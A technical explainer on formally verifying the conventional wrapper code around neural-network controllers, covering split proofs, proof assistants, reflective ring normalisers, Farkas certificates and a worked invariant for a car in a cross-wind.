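# Formal verification of the software that wraps learned models

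## What a wrapper is, and what it means to prove one correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property on every input and in every run. Engineers have used it for decades on compilers, railway signalling and flight software, where people wrote each instruction and other people can reason about it. Neural networks are poorly suited to formal verification because training produces a large table of numbers, and no entry stands for an idea such as "close to the edge of the road", so a reader can't reason about the network piece by piece.

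A network rarely runs alone. Conventional code prepares its inputs and checks, limits or replaces its outputs, and the usual proof methods apply to that code. In this report, "wrapper" means this conventional code, and "learned controller" means the trained model inside it when the model's output drives a device or a program.

The most common job of a wrapper is input scaling. Networks learn best from numbers in a narrow range, while sensors report metres or degrees. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose wrapper converts each position reading x, between −4 and 4 metres, into (x + 4)/8, which lies between 0 and 1. The wrapper may also have to convert the network's output. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for verifying neural control systems. In one of its test problems, a cart with a swinging weight, the wrapper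 subtracts 10 from the network's output to get the control signal. The wrapper does more in the report's aircraft-collision problem, which has nine small networks, one for each piece of advice the pilot may have received a second earlier. Ordinary code picks the network to run and then the highest-scoring of its nine outputs.

Other jobs are protective. A wrapper can limit an output, for example by capping a steering command. It can contain a monitor, which is code that tests at run time whether an observation or a proposed action satisfies a proved safety condition, and it can switch to a simpler fallback action when the test fails. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the example of one car following another, where the safe starting condition is a gap larger than v²/(2B), with v the relative speed and B a braking constant. A monitor for that car could check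 whether a proposed command would break the inequality, and the wrapper could brake if so. A wrapper around a language model may block an action the model proposes, such as deleting a file.

None of this is hard to program, but mistakes are easy to make. If the wrapper puts the previous sensor reading in the slot meant for the current one, the car will steer badly even with a flawless network.

### The network, the closed loop and the wrapper

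A network verifier, such as Marabou, is a specialised solver that decides whether a trained network satisfies a contract, which is a precise statement about the network's inputs and outputs. A typical contract is that every input from one region produces an output in another. The result applies to a single call of the network. It doesn't cover how a car behaves over a thousand consecutive calls, or the code that scales the input, unless the contract includes that scaling.

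Reachability analysis examines the whole closed loop, including both the network and the physics. The tool starts from a set of possible initial states, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in a moment later, and repeats. If none of these sets touches a forbidden region, the system is safe for the period the computation covers. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute with, so the tool uses somewhat larger ones, and the excess carries over into the next step.

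Sasaki and colleagues report that all four competing tools verified a cruise-control problem covering 5 seconds at ten decisions a second, or 50 steps. A spacecraft-docking problem lasts only 40 steps but went unsolved for another year, which the report attributes to a nonlinear speed limit in the specification. Simulated flights look stable, yet the set that the tool CORA computes "explodes over time". Balancing a pole on a cart for 10 seconds at 50 decisions a second takes 500 steps, and CORA verified it only with the range of starting states cut to 40 per cent of its original length in every dimension. The networks in these problems are small, with no more than a thousand neurons each.

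A proof that the wrapper is correct is about ordinary code, together with a mathematical model of the device the code controls. It assumes nothing about the network beyond what the network's contract states.

### Splitting the proof in two

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write a system of this kind as W(S(N)). N is the network, S is the conventional software around it (the wrapper), and W is the world in which the device moves. Let Φ be the safety property of the whole system and ψ the contract. In place of one proof about W(S(N)) they ask for two:

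```
ψ(N)
for every function f:  if ψ(f), then Φ(W(S(f)))
```

Substituting N for f gives Φ(W(S(N))). A network verifier proves the first line. The second line needs only ordinary mathematics and contains no network weights, so f could be a neural network, a lookup table or a handwritten formula. A team that retrains its network therefore has to redo only the first line, provided the new network still satisfies the old contract.

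Engineers want to state the contract in metres, but the bare network receives only numbers between 0 and 1. The *Vehicle* paper handles this step in a separate lemma, so the argument has three parts: the bare network has some property on scaled numbers; any network with that property satisfies the contract in metres once the scaling code surrounds it; and any controller that satisfies the contract keeps the system safe. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for the second part the "embedding gap". Network verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary program code in the scaling, and it is impractical to write out by hand a property of tens of thousands of unitless inputs.

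Splitting the proof this way lets it cover any number of time steps. The contract describes a single call to the controller and holds for every call. The proof about the rest of the system then needs an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves with any controller that meets the contract. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of steps. Each step of the argument starts from the same invariant, so the proof doesn't carry an overestimated set of states forward. By contrast, Daggitt and colleagues describe proofs from reachability tools as "rarely exceeding a few hundred time steps".

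This takes human labour. A reachability tool runs largely by itself, but here somebody has to find an invariant and a contract that fit together. The safety proof fails if the contract is too weak, and training may never produce a network that satisfies the contract if it is too strict. The contract also has to hold over a whole region of inputs, including combinations the device might never meet, so a safe system can lack a proof under the contract its designers chose. The two halves of the proof also have to be joined properly. Daggitt and colleagues know of one earlier attempt at this kind of proof, in which Teuber and colleagues proved the halves with separate tools and joined them with pen and paper.

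### What a proof assistant checks

The second half of the argument usually lives in a proof assistant, a program such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean, Agda or Isabelle/HOL in which people write proofs and the machine checks them. Two lines are enough to show the parts:

```
clamp(u) = max(−1, min(1, u))
for every u:  −1 ≤ clamp(u)  and  clamp(u) ≤ 1
```

The wrapper code max(−1, min(1, u)) limits an output u to the range from −1 to 1. To prove that it does, one must prove that the result is at least −1 and that it is at most 1. Each of these statements is a proof obligation. The first holds because the larger of two numbers is at least as large as either of them, and one of the two is −1. The second holds because −1 and min(1, u) are both at most 1, since the smaller of two numbers never exceeds either of them, so the larger of −1 and min(1, u) is also at most 1.

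A user of the proof assistant can write out these steps one by one from a library of known facts, but more often the user calls a tactic, a program that searches for the steps automatically. Tactics can be large and can have bugs. In the usual design, however, a tactic has to produce a complete proof, and a small separate component, the kernel, checks every step. A buggy tactic can therefore waste the user's time, but it can produce a false theorem only if the kernel is also wrong.

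The proof covers only the property on the second line. If the programmer swaps the two constants and writes max(1, min(−1, u)), the function always returns 1, which in a car would mean a permanent hard turn. The claim still holds, and the kernel still accepts its proof. A careful specification would add a line requiring that clamp(u) = u when u is already between −1 and 1.

Every machine-checked theorem has a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct, but hasn't been proved so, for the theorem to hold of the running system. For the clamp, it includes the kernel, the match between the mathematical function and the code on the device, and the compiler and processor. Daggitt and colleagues write the contract for a learned controller once, in a small language called Vehicle, whose compiler translates it into queries for a network verifier and into the language of a proof assistant.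 The proof assistant never examines the network. In Agda the network is a postulate, in Rocq its contract is an axiom, and in Isabelle/HOL the contract is an explicit assumption of every later theorem. The kernel checks only what follows from the contract, so a learned controller adds the Vehicle compiler and the network verifier to the trusted base.

Daggitt and colleagues argue that the risk of a mismatch between Vehicle and the proof assistant is low in practice because the Vehicle language is so small, but their appendix gives some reason for caution. The printed Agda file scales the car's input as (x + 4)/8, while the printed Rocq file omits the brackets and has x + 4/8, which is a different function. Both give 0.5 at the centre of the road, but at x = 4 the Agda version gives 1 and the Rocq version gives 4.5. The slip may be only in the listing. If it were in the compiler, Rocq would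 hold an axiom about a network scaled differently from the one the verifier had checked, and its kernel would not detect the error because it does not check axioms.

A proof covers every input, whereas testing covers only a sample. Testing is therefore much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. CORA, for example, simulates random runs before it attempts a proof, because one unsafe run is enough to disprove a safety claim. Among the problems in Sasaki and colleagues, a single simulated run from one corner of the starting set refuted the safety claim for a double pendulum under the controller labelled "more robust". The simulations of the docking spacecraft were well behaved, but that did not prove it safe. A test can, however, run the real program on the real device, including whatever the mathematical model leaves out, so a proof is not a reason to stop testing.

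### A car in a cross-wind

*The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program* (Boyer, Green and Moore, 1990) describes a small system that illustrates most of these ideas. Boyer, Green and Moore had a machine prove that a hand-written controller keeps a vehicle within three units of a straight course in a variable wind. They also proved that the vehicle returns to its course if the wind stays steady for at least four sampling intervals. Imandra, a company with a prover of the same name, later used the controller as a worked example in its documentation. Daggitt and colleagues kept the vehicle and the wind but replaced the controller with a neural network.

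The car travels along a straight road 6 units wide, and only its sideways motion matters. Four numbers describe its state: the wind speed w, the position y measured from the middle of the road, the sideways velocity v, and the latest sensor reading s. In each time step the surroundings supply two more numbers, a wind shift d and a sensor error e. With a prime for the new values, the update is:

```
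w′ = w + d
y′ = y + v + w′
s′ = y′ + e
v′ = v + controller(s′, s)
```

The controller receives the current and previous sensor readings and outputs a change in velocity, which first affects the position one step later. It has no access to the wind or the true position. The model also omits what happens between steps. Daggitt and colleagues say that continuous equations would describe the car better and that they chose discrete steps for simplicity.

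Two assumptions limit the surroundings: the wind shifts by at most 1 per step (|d| ≤ 1), and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 (|e| ≤ 0.25). The claim is that under these limits the car never leaves the road, meaning y always stays between −3 and 3. Formally, for every finite list of wind shifts and sensor errors within the limits, the car is on the road after the last item in the list. The list can have any length, so the claim covers unlimited time.

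Without steering, the claim is false. If the car starts in the middle of the road with no sideways velocity and no wind, and the wind rises by 1 at every step, the car is at 1 after one step, at 3 after two and at 6 after three. The limits restrict how fast the wind changes but not its strength, which can be anything up to n in either direction after n steps. So the set of reachable states keeps growing for as long as a tool computes it, even if the tool made no approximations. Testing doesn't solve the problem either, because trying only the largest, smallest and zero values for the wind shift and the sensor error gives nine cases per step, and about 3.5 billion sequences after ten steps.

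The contract concerns the controller alone. Write x0 for the current reading and x1 for the previous one:

```
if |x0| ≤ 3.25 and |x1| ≤ 3.25,
then |controller(x0, x1) + 2·x0 − x1| < 1.25
```

The figure 3.25 is half the width of the road plus the largest sensor error, so the condition covers every reading the sensor can give while the car is on the road. The output must lie within 1.25 of x1 − 2·x0, which equals −x0 − (x0 − x1). The first term, −x0, corrects for the distance from the middle of the road, and the second, −(x0 − x1), corrects for the drift since the last reading.

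In the example above, suppose the previous reading was 0 and the sensor reads 1.25 after the first gust, when the true position is 1. The contract then allows any output between −3.75 and −1.25. If the controller outputs the middle value, −2.5, the second gust leaves the car at 1 − 2.5 + 2 = 0.5, whereas the unsteered car was already at the edge. The contract allows a band of outputs 2.5 units wide for every pair of readings, which leaves the network a good deal of freedom. It applies to the network together with its input scaling, so the readings are in metres.

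The car and its relatives raise eight kinds of proof obligation:

- Equations: substituting the update rules into one another should turn the next position into an expression in which the old position and the wind speed cancel out.
- Inequalities: from the limits on the wind shift, the sensor error and the controller's deviation, it has to follow that the position stays between −3 and 3.
- The network's own contract: someone has to show that the trained network really does stay inside its band for every pair of readings.
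- Monitor conditions: where a wrapper tests proposed actions at run time, passing the test has to guarantee safety until the next test.
- Exponentials: a controller that doses a drug acts on a concentration that decays exponentially in the blood, and the proof has to bound that curve.
- Machine arithmetic: the proofs above treat numbers as exact, while the processor rounds nearly every result.
- Undecidable questions: for some classes of question about programs, such as whether a loop always ends, no algorithm answers every instance correctly.
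- Policies for language-model agents: the wrapper has to block every tool call that a written policy forbids, whatever text the model produces.

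## Proving equations by reflection with a verified normaliser

The contract for the car's controller bounds c + 2·x0 − x1, where c is the controller's output, but the safety claim is about the car's position. Deriving a bound on one from a bound on the other requires an equation that links them. That equation only rearranges sums and is easy to do by hand, but a kernel accepts it only with a proof from the laws of addition. For the car's equation, that proof would take dozens of steps. Even turning (x + (−y)) + x into (−y) + (x + x) takes two: commutativity swaps the first two terms, and associativity moves the brackets.

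A normaliser replaces these steps with a computation. It rewrites an expression to a standard form, so that expressions which differ only in the order and grouping of their terms become identical. (Input scaling, which source code often calls "normalising", is unrelated.) Once someone has proved that the normaliser never changes an expression's value, running it on both sides of an equation and getting identical results proves the equation. This is an example of reflection, which means proving a goal by running, inside the proof assistant, a procedure already proved correct there.

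### From a formula to data

A function that receives the number x + y receives only a number, and can't recover whether the user wrote x + y or y + x. The method therefore starts with reification, which turns the formula into a data structure that a function can take apart. Sakaguchi (2022), in *Reflexive tactics for algebra, revisited*, gives a compact version for additive groups, which are collections with a zero, a negation and an addition that obey the usual laws. The integers, the rationals and the reals are all examples. With the names shortened, an expression takes one of four forms:

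```
X j        the variable number j, counting from 0
O          zero
Opp a      the negative of the expression a
Add a b    the sum of the expressions a and b
```

An evaluation function leads back from data to values. It takes a list m, the variable map, which holds the value of each variable:

```
eval m (X j)     = item j of m
eval m O         = 0
eval m (Opp a)   = −(eval m a)
eval m (Add a b) = eval m a + eval m b
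```

The normaliser turns an expression into a list of integers, one coefficient for each variable, so that [1; −2] stands for X0 − 2·X1. A simple way to write it follows the same four cases:

```
norm (X j)     = 1 in place j, 0 in every other place
norm O         = 0 in every place
norm (Opp a)   = norm a with every sign changed
norm (Add a b) = norm a and norm b added place by place
```

The soundness theorem connects the two functions:

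```
for every list m and all expressions a and b:
if every entry of norm (Add a (Opp b)) is 0,
then eval m a = eval m b
```

The theorem's proof uses induction over the four forms of expression to show that evaluating the list of coefficients with the values from m always gives the value of the original expression. For Add, for example, the lists for a and b have the right values by the induction hypothesis, and the laws of addition guarantee that adding the lists place by place gives the value of the sum. The proof uses commutativity and associativity once, in this step, and later uses of the theorem don't have to mention them. If the difference of two expressions has only zero coefficients, its value is therefore 0 and the expressions are equal.

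Now take the goal x + (−y) + x = (−y) + (x + x). Reification produces the variable map [x; y] and two expressions:

```
left:   Add (Add (X 0) (Opp (X 1))) (X 0)
right:  Add (Opp (X 1)) (Add (X 0) (X 0))
```

The normaliser computes [1; 0] + [0; −1] + [1; 0] = [2; −1] for the left side of the equation. It adds the same three lists in another order for the right side and again gets [2; −1]. The difference is [0; 0], so the goal follows from the theorem.

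The finished proof contains the two reified expressions, the variable map and the name of the theorem. To check it, the kernel evaluates both expressions with the list [x; y] and confirms that the results are the two sides of the goal. It also runs the normaliser and confirms that every coefficient of the difference is 0.

The first of these computations matters because nobody has proved the reifier correct. No function inside the logic can inspect how the user wrote a formula, so the reifier has to be an outside program, which Sakaguchi writes in Elpi. If it translated a minus as a plus, the resulting expression would not evaluate to the goal, and the kernel would reject the proof.

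### The car's identity

Write p for the car's old position, v for its old sideways velocity, w for the new wind speed, c for the network's output, and e and e′ for the old and new sensor errors. After one step the car is at p + v + w and its velocity is v + c. If the wind then stays the same, another step takes it to (p + v + w) + (v + c) + w. The old sensor reading was p + e and the new one is p + v + w + e′. The proof needs this equation:

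```
(p + v + w) + (v + c) + w
    =  c + 2(p + v + w + e′) − (p + e) − 2e′ + e
```

The first three terms on the right, the network's output plus twice the new reading minus the old one, add up to the quantity that the contract limits. The only other terms are the two sensor errors, so the equation expresses the next position without separate terms for the old position, the velocity or the wind speed, all of which could be hard to bound. A new gust adds its own shift to this position.

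The additive-group syntax has no multiplication by 2 and no subtraction, so the reifier writes 2s as s + s and a − b as a + (−b). With the variables in the order p, v, w, c, e, e′, both sides normalise to [1; 2; 2; 1; 0; 0]. On the right, p is added twice and subtracted once, leaving 1, and the errors e and e′ cancel.

In the earlier example with the first gust, w is 1, e′ is 0.25, c is −2.5 and the other three are 0. The left side is 1 − 2.5 + 1 = −0.5, and the right side is −2.5 + 2.5 − 0 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.5.

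If the proof had + 2e′ instead of − 2e′, the last coefficient would be 4 on the right side and 0 on the left, which would also show where the mistake is.

The letter c stands for the call to the controller. A reifier has no rule for neural networks, so it records the call in the variable map as another unknown. Daggitt and colleagues report that the network in the original Vehicle paper has over 20,000 nodes. It contributes only a single coefficient of 1 to this computation.

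The same identity holds in every proof assistant with a suitable number type, but the types differ. The Agda standard library has no standard version of the real numbers, so Daggitt and colleagues translate the reals in their specification into rationals for Agda. They consider this sound as long as the network contains no operation such as tanh, whose results may be irrational. The coefficients are the same for reals and rationals because the soundness theorem covers every additive group.

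### Soundness and completeness

The theorem above establishes soundness, meaning that if the normal forms of two expressions agree, their values agree. Completeness is the converse, that if an equation follows from the laws, the normal forms of its two sides agree. A function that returns every expression unchanged is a sound normaliser, but it can prove only equations whose two sides are already identical.

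Trust in a normaliser depends only on its soundness. A sound but incomplete normaliser fails on some true equations, which the user then has to prove another way, but it never accepts a false one. Designers therefore always prove soundness inside the proof assistant and can leave completeness to an argument on paper or to experience. For additive groups, the completeness argument is short. If a variable has a nonzero coefficient in the difference of the two sides, setting that variable to 1 and all the others to 0 gives the sides different integer values, so the equation can't follow from the group laws.

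A normaliser is complete only for a particular set of laws. For example, the equation (x + 16)·(x − 16) = x² is false for ordinary integers, because the left side is x² − 256, but true for unsigned 8-bit integers, where 256 wraps around to 0. A normaliser that uses only the general laws can't prove it. Lean's manual page *Algebraic Solver (Commutative Rings, Fields)* lists this equation as one its solver proves, because the solver also takes into account the number at which a type wraps around. Wrap-around integers still obey the general laws, so every equation a plain normaliser proves also holds for them. This doesn't extend to floating-point numbers, which don't even obey associativity.

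### Multiplication and the nested Horner form

Input scaling, squared speeds and products of time and velocity all need multiplication. A commutative ring is an additive group with a multiplication that is commutative and associative, distributes over addition and has a 1. A list with one coefficient per variable is no longer enough, because x², xy and x²y are different terms.

One standard form for a polynomial is a sorted sum of products. The normaliser multiplies everything out, sorts the factors of each product, combines like terms and sorts the result. The Rocq manual gives the example x(3 + yx + 25(1 − z)) + zx, which becomes 28x − 24xz + x²y. Every polynomial equals exactly one such sum, so comparing the sums for the two sides decides whether an equation holds.

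Rocq's tactic for these equations, ring, stores the sum in a more compact way that Benjamin Grégoire and Assia Mahboubi published in 2005. It picks one variable and writes the polynomial as P·xⁿ + Q, where Q no longer contains x, and then treats P and Q in the same way. With x first, the example becomes

```
(y·x + (28 − 24z))·x + 0
```

The form is called "nested" because the coefficients of x are themselves polynomials in y and z, and "Horner" after the scheme for evaluating a polynomial without computing each power separately. The exponent n lets the form skip missing powers, so x¹⁰⁰ + 1 needs one level of nesting instead of a hundred.

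As before, the soundness theorem in Rocq states that evaluating an expression gives the same result as evaluating its normal form, for every variable map. The syntax has more cases, with constants, subtraction, multiplication and powers.

A computer can't decide in general whether two real numbers are equal, so the normaliser can't add up coefficients that are arbitrary reals. Rocq lets whoever sets up the tactic choose a separate type for the coefficients, such as the integers or the rationals, and supply a proof that converting them to reals respects addition and multiplication. The normaliser then does its arithmetic in that type. An older Rocq tactic had no constants except 0 and 1, so it treated 34 and 12 as two more unknowns and couldn't simplify 34 + 2x − x + 12 to x + 46.

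### Division and the stopping point of a braking car

Suppose a car at position x has speed v and brakes with constant deceleration b. It will come to rest at x + v²/(2b). After it has braked for a time t, it is at x + vt − bt²/2 and its speed is v − bt. A wrapper that recomputes the stopping point at that moment should get the same answer as before:

```
x + vt − bt²/2 + (v − bt)²/(2b)  =  x + v²/(2b)
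```

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. After two seconds it has covered 30 metres and slowed to 10 metres per second, and it needs another 10 metres to stop. The equation shows that braking doesn't change the stopping point, so "the stopping point lies before the obstacle" is a good candidate for an invariant.

Rational expressions of this kind belong to fields, which are commutative rings in which one can divide by anything except 0. Rocq's field tactic brings both sides to a common denominator and leaves the numerators to ring. Here the denominator is 2b, and the remaining equation is

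```
2bx + 2bvt − b²t² + (v − bt)²  =  2bx + v²
```

Expanding the square gives v² − 2bvt + b²t², the terms with t cancel, and `ring` closes the goal. The `field` tactic also returns a side condition that each denominator is nonzero. Since 2 is nonzero, the user has to prove only b ≠ 0, which follows if the model includes the assumption b > 0, meaning that the brakes work.

The braking equation needs the condition b ≠ 0. Many proof assistants make division a total function and assign 1/0 an arbitrary value, which is 0 in Lean. If b = 0, the left side then becomes x + vt and the right side becomes x. The right side would imply that a car without brakes has already stopped. Some equations still hold under this convention, and Lean's solver splits the proof into the case where a denominator is 0 and the case where it isn't. It proves 1/a + 1/(2a) = 3/(2a) without any assumption on a, because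 all three fractions are 0 when a is 0.

Side conditions can sometimes be proved automatically too. If n is an integer and the equation (n² − 1)/(n − 1) = n + 1 is stated in a field containing the integers, such as the rationals, the tactic requires a proof that n − 1 ≠ 0 in that field. Sakaguchi automatically reduces this condition to n ≠ 1 in the integers, which a tactic for linear integer arithmetic can often prove.

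The equation holds for any t, even after the car should have stopped. At six seconds, the formulas put the example car at 30 metres with a speed of −10, driving backwards, and the equation still gives 40. Real brakes don't reverse a car, so the safety proof must add the condition that t is at most v/b. The equation also assumes that b is constant, so a proof for varying brake force needs more than this identity. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car with a neural controller avoids collisions on a highway even when the brake force varies over time.

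### Computation or an explicit proof

A tactic can also rewrite the goal step by step and record each use of a law in the proof. Samuel Boutin's first tactic for ring equations in Rocq did this. Each step put a copy of the whole surrounding formula into the proof, and according to the Rocq manual, the proofs grew too big for the type checker. Boutin then rewrote the tactic to use reflection, an approach he described in 1997. Proofs from the current `ring` tactic grow only in proportion to the number of additions and multiplications in the expressions.

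The saving becomes important with large equations. Sakaguchi tested a version of the `field` tactic on a formal proof that ζ(3) is irrational. The largest equation in the comparison had 113,657 nodes after reification, and the tactic proved it in about 27 seconds.

Reflection takes more work at the start, because someone has to prove the normaliser correct before using it to prove equations. *Lean-SMT* (2025), which brings the results of automatic solvers into Lean, includes a verified polynomial normaliser whose correctness proof took around 70 theorems and 620 lines. A tactic that builds explicit proofs doesn't need a correctness proof of its own, because the kernel checks each proof it builds.

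Lean now has tactics of both kinds. The ring tactic of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, normalises both sides of an equation in a program outside the logic and builds an explicit proof as it runs. It also accepts variables in exponents, so it can prove 2·2ⁿ·b = b·2ⁿ⁺¹, which isn't strictly a ring equation. Sakaguchi reports that people consider explicit proofs faster in Lean, but expects them not to scale to equations with very large normal forms.

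The newer tactic, grind, arrived with Lean 4.22. De Moura, who developed it with Kim Morrison, describes it as several engines that add the facts they find to a shared workspace. According to *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), grind assumes that the goal is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. One of the engines handles commutative rings and uses proof by reflection, according to Lean's *Init.Grind.Ring.CommSolver*. Sakaguchi writes that reflection is also common in Agda and Rocq.

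A reflective proof relies on computation, so its speed depends on how the kernel computes. With an older version of MathComp, a large library for Rocq, Sakaguchi found that checking 6·6 = 36 in the rational numbers took 36 seconds. The kernel had unfolded too many definitions, and every operation on rationals computed a greatest common divisor.

Rocq has two faster evaluators for such work: vm_compute, which compiles the expression to code for a virtual machine, and native_compute, which compiles it to machine code. Sakaguchi recommends them for running the normaliser, where the kernel only needs the answer "true".

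Using vm_compute adds its compiler and virtual machine to the trusted base, and using native_compute adds the whole route to machine code. If a bug in either evaluator made it return "true" for two different normal forms, the kernel would accept a false equation. The soundness theorem would not prevent this, because it guarantees equality only when the normal forms agree.

*Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026) attributes the high confidence in a Lean proof to Lean's small kernel. Using a fast evaluator loses part of that advantage, and a wrapper usually doesn't need one. The car's identity, for example, has six coefficients, so even the slowest evaluator is fast enough.

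### Hypotheses, unfamiliar operators and case splits

Had the author of the car proof written s′ for the new reading and s for the old one, the equation would have been

```
(p + v + w) + (v + c) + w  =  c + 2s′ − s − 2e′ + e
```

The normaliser rejects this equation because s′ has coefficient 2 on the right side and 0 on the left. Plain ring does not use the hypothesis s′ = p + v + w + e′, which is elsewhere in the proof. The simplest fix is to substitute the definitions first. In Rocq, the user can also pass hypotheses to ring, provided each has a single product on its left side. For example, given the hypothesis 2ab = 30, ring proves (a + b)² = a² + b² + 30.

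Other hypotheses need a search. Rocq has a tactic, nsatz, that looks for polynomials by which to multiply the hypotheses so that they add up to the goal. In one of its examples the hypotheses are x + y + z = 0, xy + xz + yz = 0 and xyz = 0, and the goal is x³ = 0. The multipliers x², −x and 1 work:

```
x³  =  x²·(x + y + z)  −  x·(xy + xz + yz)  +  xyz
```

This is an ordinary ring equation with no hypotheses, and a normaliser can check it. Each bracket is 0 by hypothesis, and the last term is also 0, so x³ is 0. Finding the multipliers can take a lot of computation, but we don't have to trust the search because Rocq checks its result. The multipliers are a simple example of a certificate, which is the main tool for proving inequalities.

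Lean's grind does a similar search, but the user doesn't have to specify which hypotheses to use. Its ring engine turns an equation such as xy + x − 2 = 0 into a rule for replacing xy with −x + 2, and adds further rules until the order of replacement no longer affects the result. The proof it builds is again a sum of multiples of the hypotheses.

These searches also miss some true implications. For real numbers, x² + y² = 0 implies x = 0, but no multiplier can prove it, because the same calculation would be valid for complex numbers, where x = 1 and y = i satisfy the hypothesis. The implication holds for real numbers because their squares are never negative, which is a fact about order that the ring laws don't cover.

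When the reifier has no rule for an operator, it replaces the whole term with a variable. This was convenient for the network, but it also loses useful facts. If a wrapper converts an integer count n to a real number, ring treats real(n + 1) and real(n) as unrelated variables and can't prove that they differ by 1. Sakaguchi adds a preprocessing step, with its own soundness theorem, that moves such conversions inwards until they apply only to single variables. For Lean, *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) describes a separate tactic that can move conversions in the goal before ring runs.

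A reifier that compares terms as written can treat equal terms as different. For example, a wrapper proof might contain controller(s′, s) on one side of an equation and controller(e′ + p + v + w, s) on the other. The arguments are equal, but the reifier records the two calls as different unknowns, so the user has to make the arguments identical first. Sakaguchi had the same problem even with addition, because MathComp can express integer addition in two ways through its hierarchy of structures, and the resulting terms are written differently. His solution is to look for the operator's name and have the proof assistant compute whether the rest of the term agrees.

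Subtraction on natural numbers also causes problems, because proof assistants usually define 3 − 5 as 0. The equation (n − 1) + 1 = n then fails at n = 0. Mathlib's *ring tactic* supports subtraction only in a full ring, where every number has a negative.

Wrappers contain many conditionals. Rocq's ring tactic also treats the expression "if b then 4 else f(3)" as one unknown, so it cannot prove an equation that depends on which branch the program takes. The proof must first split into a case where b is true and a case where b is false, and ring can then handle each one. Ten independent conditionals can produce 1,024 cases this way.

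Lean's grind makes such splits itself, but according to its manual, problems with thousands or millions of them overwhelm its search. It also has to choose where to split. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, trained four models to predict the right split from features of the goal, and none did better than chance. Only trying a split shows whether it leads to an explosion of further cases. A more modest approach, looking a little way ahead after the standard tactic has failed, proved five theorems on which grind otherwise timed out.

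Maximum, minimum and absolute value are defined by cases. The equation max(a, b) + min(a, b) = a + b holds for all real numbers, but ring cannot prove it directly because it treats max(a, b), min(a, b), a and b as four unrelated unknowns. If a ≤ b, the left side is b + a, and otherwise it is a + b. ring proves the equation in both cases. The equation missing from the clamp's specification, clamp(u) = u when u is between −1 and 1, also has a proof that depends entirely on inequalities.

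Expressions that combine maxima and minima with addition and multiplication by constants also have a standard form. *The Banach lattice Lean library* (2026) proves that each can be written as one maximum of linear terms minus another. For example, the absolute value of x is max(x, −x) − 0. Two expressions in this form can look different but always be equal, as max(x, 0) and max(x, 0, x/2) are, so the library's tactic doesn't just compare the written forms. It proves inequalities that hold for the real numbers, using a solver for linear arithmetic, and proves an equation by proving an inequality in each direction.

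## Proving inequalities with certificates and quantifier elimination

The car's identity leaves an inequality to prove. Write r for c + 2s′ − s, the quantity that the contract limits, where s′ and s are the new and old sensor readings. If the wind next shifts by d, the identity puts the car at r − 2e′ + e + d. The contract and the limits on the surroundings give four facts about these terms:

```
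r < 1.25,    −e′ ≤ 0.25,    e ≤ 0.25,    d ≤ 1
```

Taking the second fact twice and the others once, and adding everything up, gives

```
r − 2e′ + e + d  <  1.25 + 2·0.25 + 0.25 + 1  =  3
```

so the car stays on the road on that side. The multipliers 1, 2, 1 and 1 are a certificate that anyone can check by addition.

### Farkas' lemma

Gyula Farkas published the theorem behind this method in 1902. It concerns linear inequalities, in which variables appear only with constant coefficients:

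```
Let L1 ≤ b1, ..., Lk ≤ bk be linear inequalities over the real numbers.
Exactly one of these is true:
(a) some values of the variables satisfy all of them;
(b) there are multipliers m1, ..., mk ≥ 0 such that
    m1·L1 + ... + mk·Lk = 0   and   m1·b1 + ... + mk·bk < 0.
```

In case (b), the inequalities can't all hold, because their weighted sum implies that 0 is at most some negative number. A total of exactly 0 on the right is also enough if at least one strict inequality has a positive multiplier, because the sum is then 0 < 0.

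To prove a goal, a tactic adds the goal's negation to the hypotheses and looks for multipliers as in (b). The negated goal for the car is r − 2e′ + e + d ≥ 3, or −r + 2e′ − e − d ≤ −3. With multiplier 1 for this inequality and 1, 2, 1, 1 for the others, the variables cancel and the constants add up to 3 − 3 = 0. The contract's bound is strict, so the sum is the contradiction 0 < 0.

Finding the multipliers is a linear programming problem, and the search can use any algorithm and programming language. A verified normaliser then computes the weighted sum and confirms that every variable has coefficient 0. If a bug in the search produced 1, 1, 1, 1 instead, the sum would still contain e′, and the check would fail. Rocq's `lra` tactic checks the multipliers by reflection. Lean's `linarith` builds an explicit proof and uses `ring` to prove that the terms cancel.

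The lemma also makes the method complete over the real numbers. If a linear inequality follows from linear hypotheses, multipliers exist, and a thorough search finds them. The method is not complete for integers. For example, 2x = 1 has no integer solution, but multipliers cannot refute it because x = 1/2 is a real solution. Proof assistants therefore have separate tactics for integers.

### The car's invariant

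The calculation so far covers one position, and the claim is about every position the car will ever have. A proof by induction on "the car is on the road" alone doesn't work, because a car in the middle of the road with a sideways velocity of 10 is on the road now and off it a step later. The invariant has to limit the velocity and the wind too, although either of them can become large. It can do so by limiting only their sum with the position:

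```
|y + v + w| < 2,    |y| < 3,    |s − y| ≤ 0.25
```

At the start all four numbers are 0, so the invariant holds. Now suppose that it holds in some state and the car takes one more step:

1. The new position is y + v + w + d. The first three terms add up to less than 2 in size and the wind shift is at most 1, so the new position is less than 3 in size.
2. The new sensor reading is off by at most 0.25, so it is less than 3.25 in size. The same is true of the old reading, by the second and third parts of the invariant.
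3. Both readings are therefore in the range for which the contract holds, and |r| < 1.25.
4. By the identity, the new sum of position, velocity and wind equals r − 2e′ + e, which is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2 in size.

All three parts hold again after the step, so by induction they hold after any number of steps. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety in four provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

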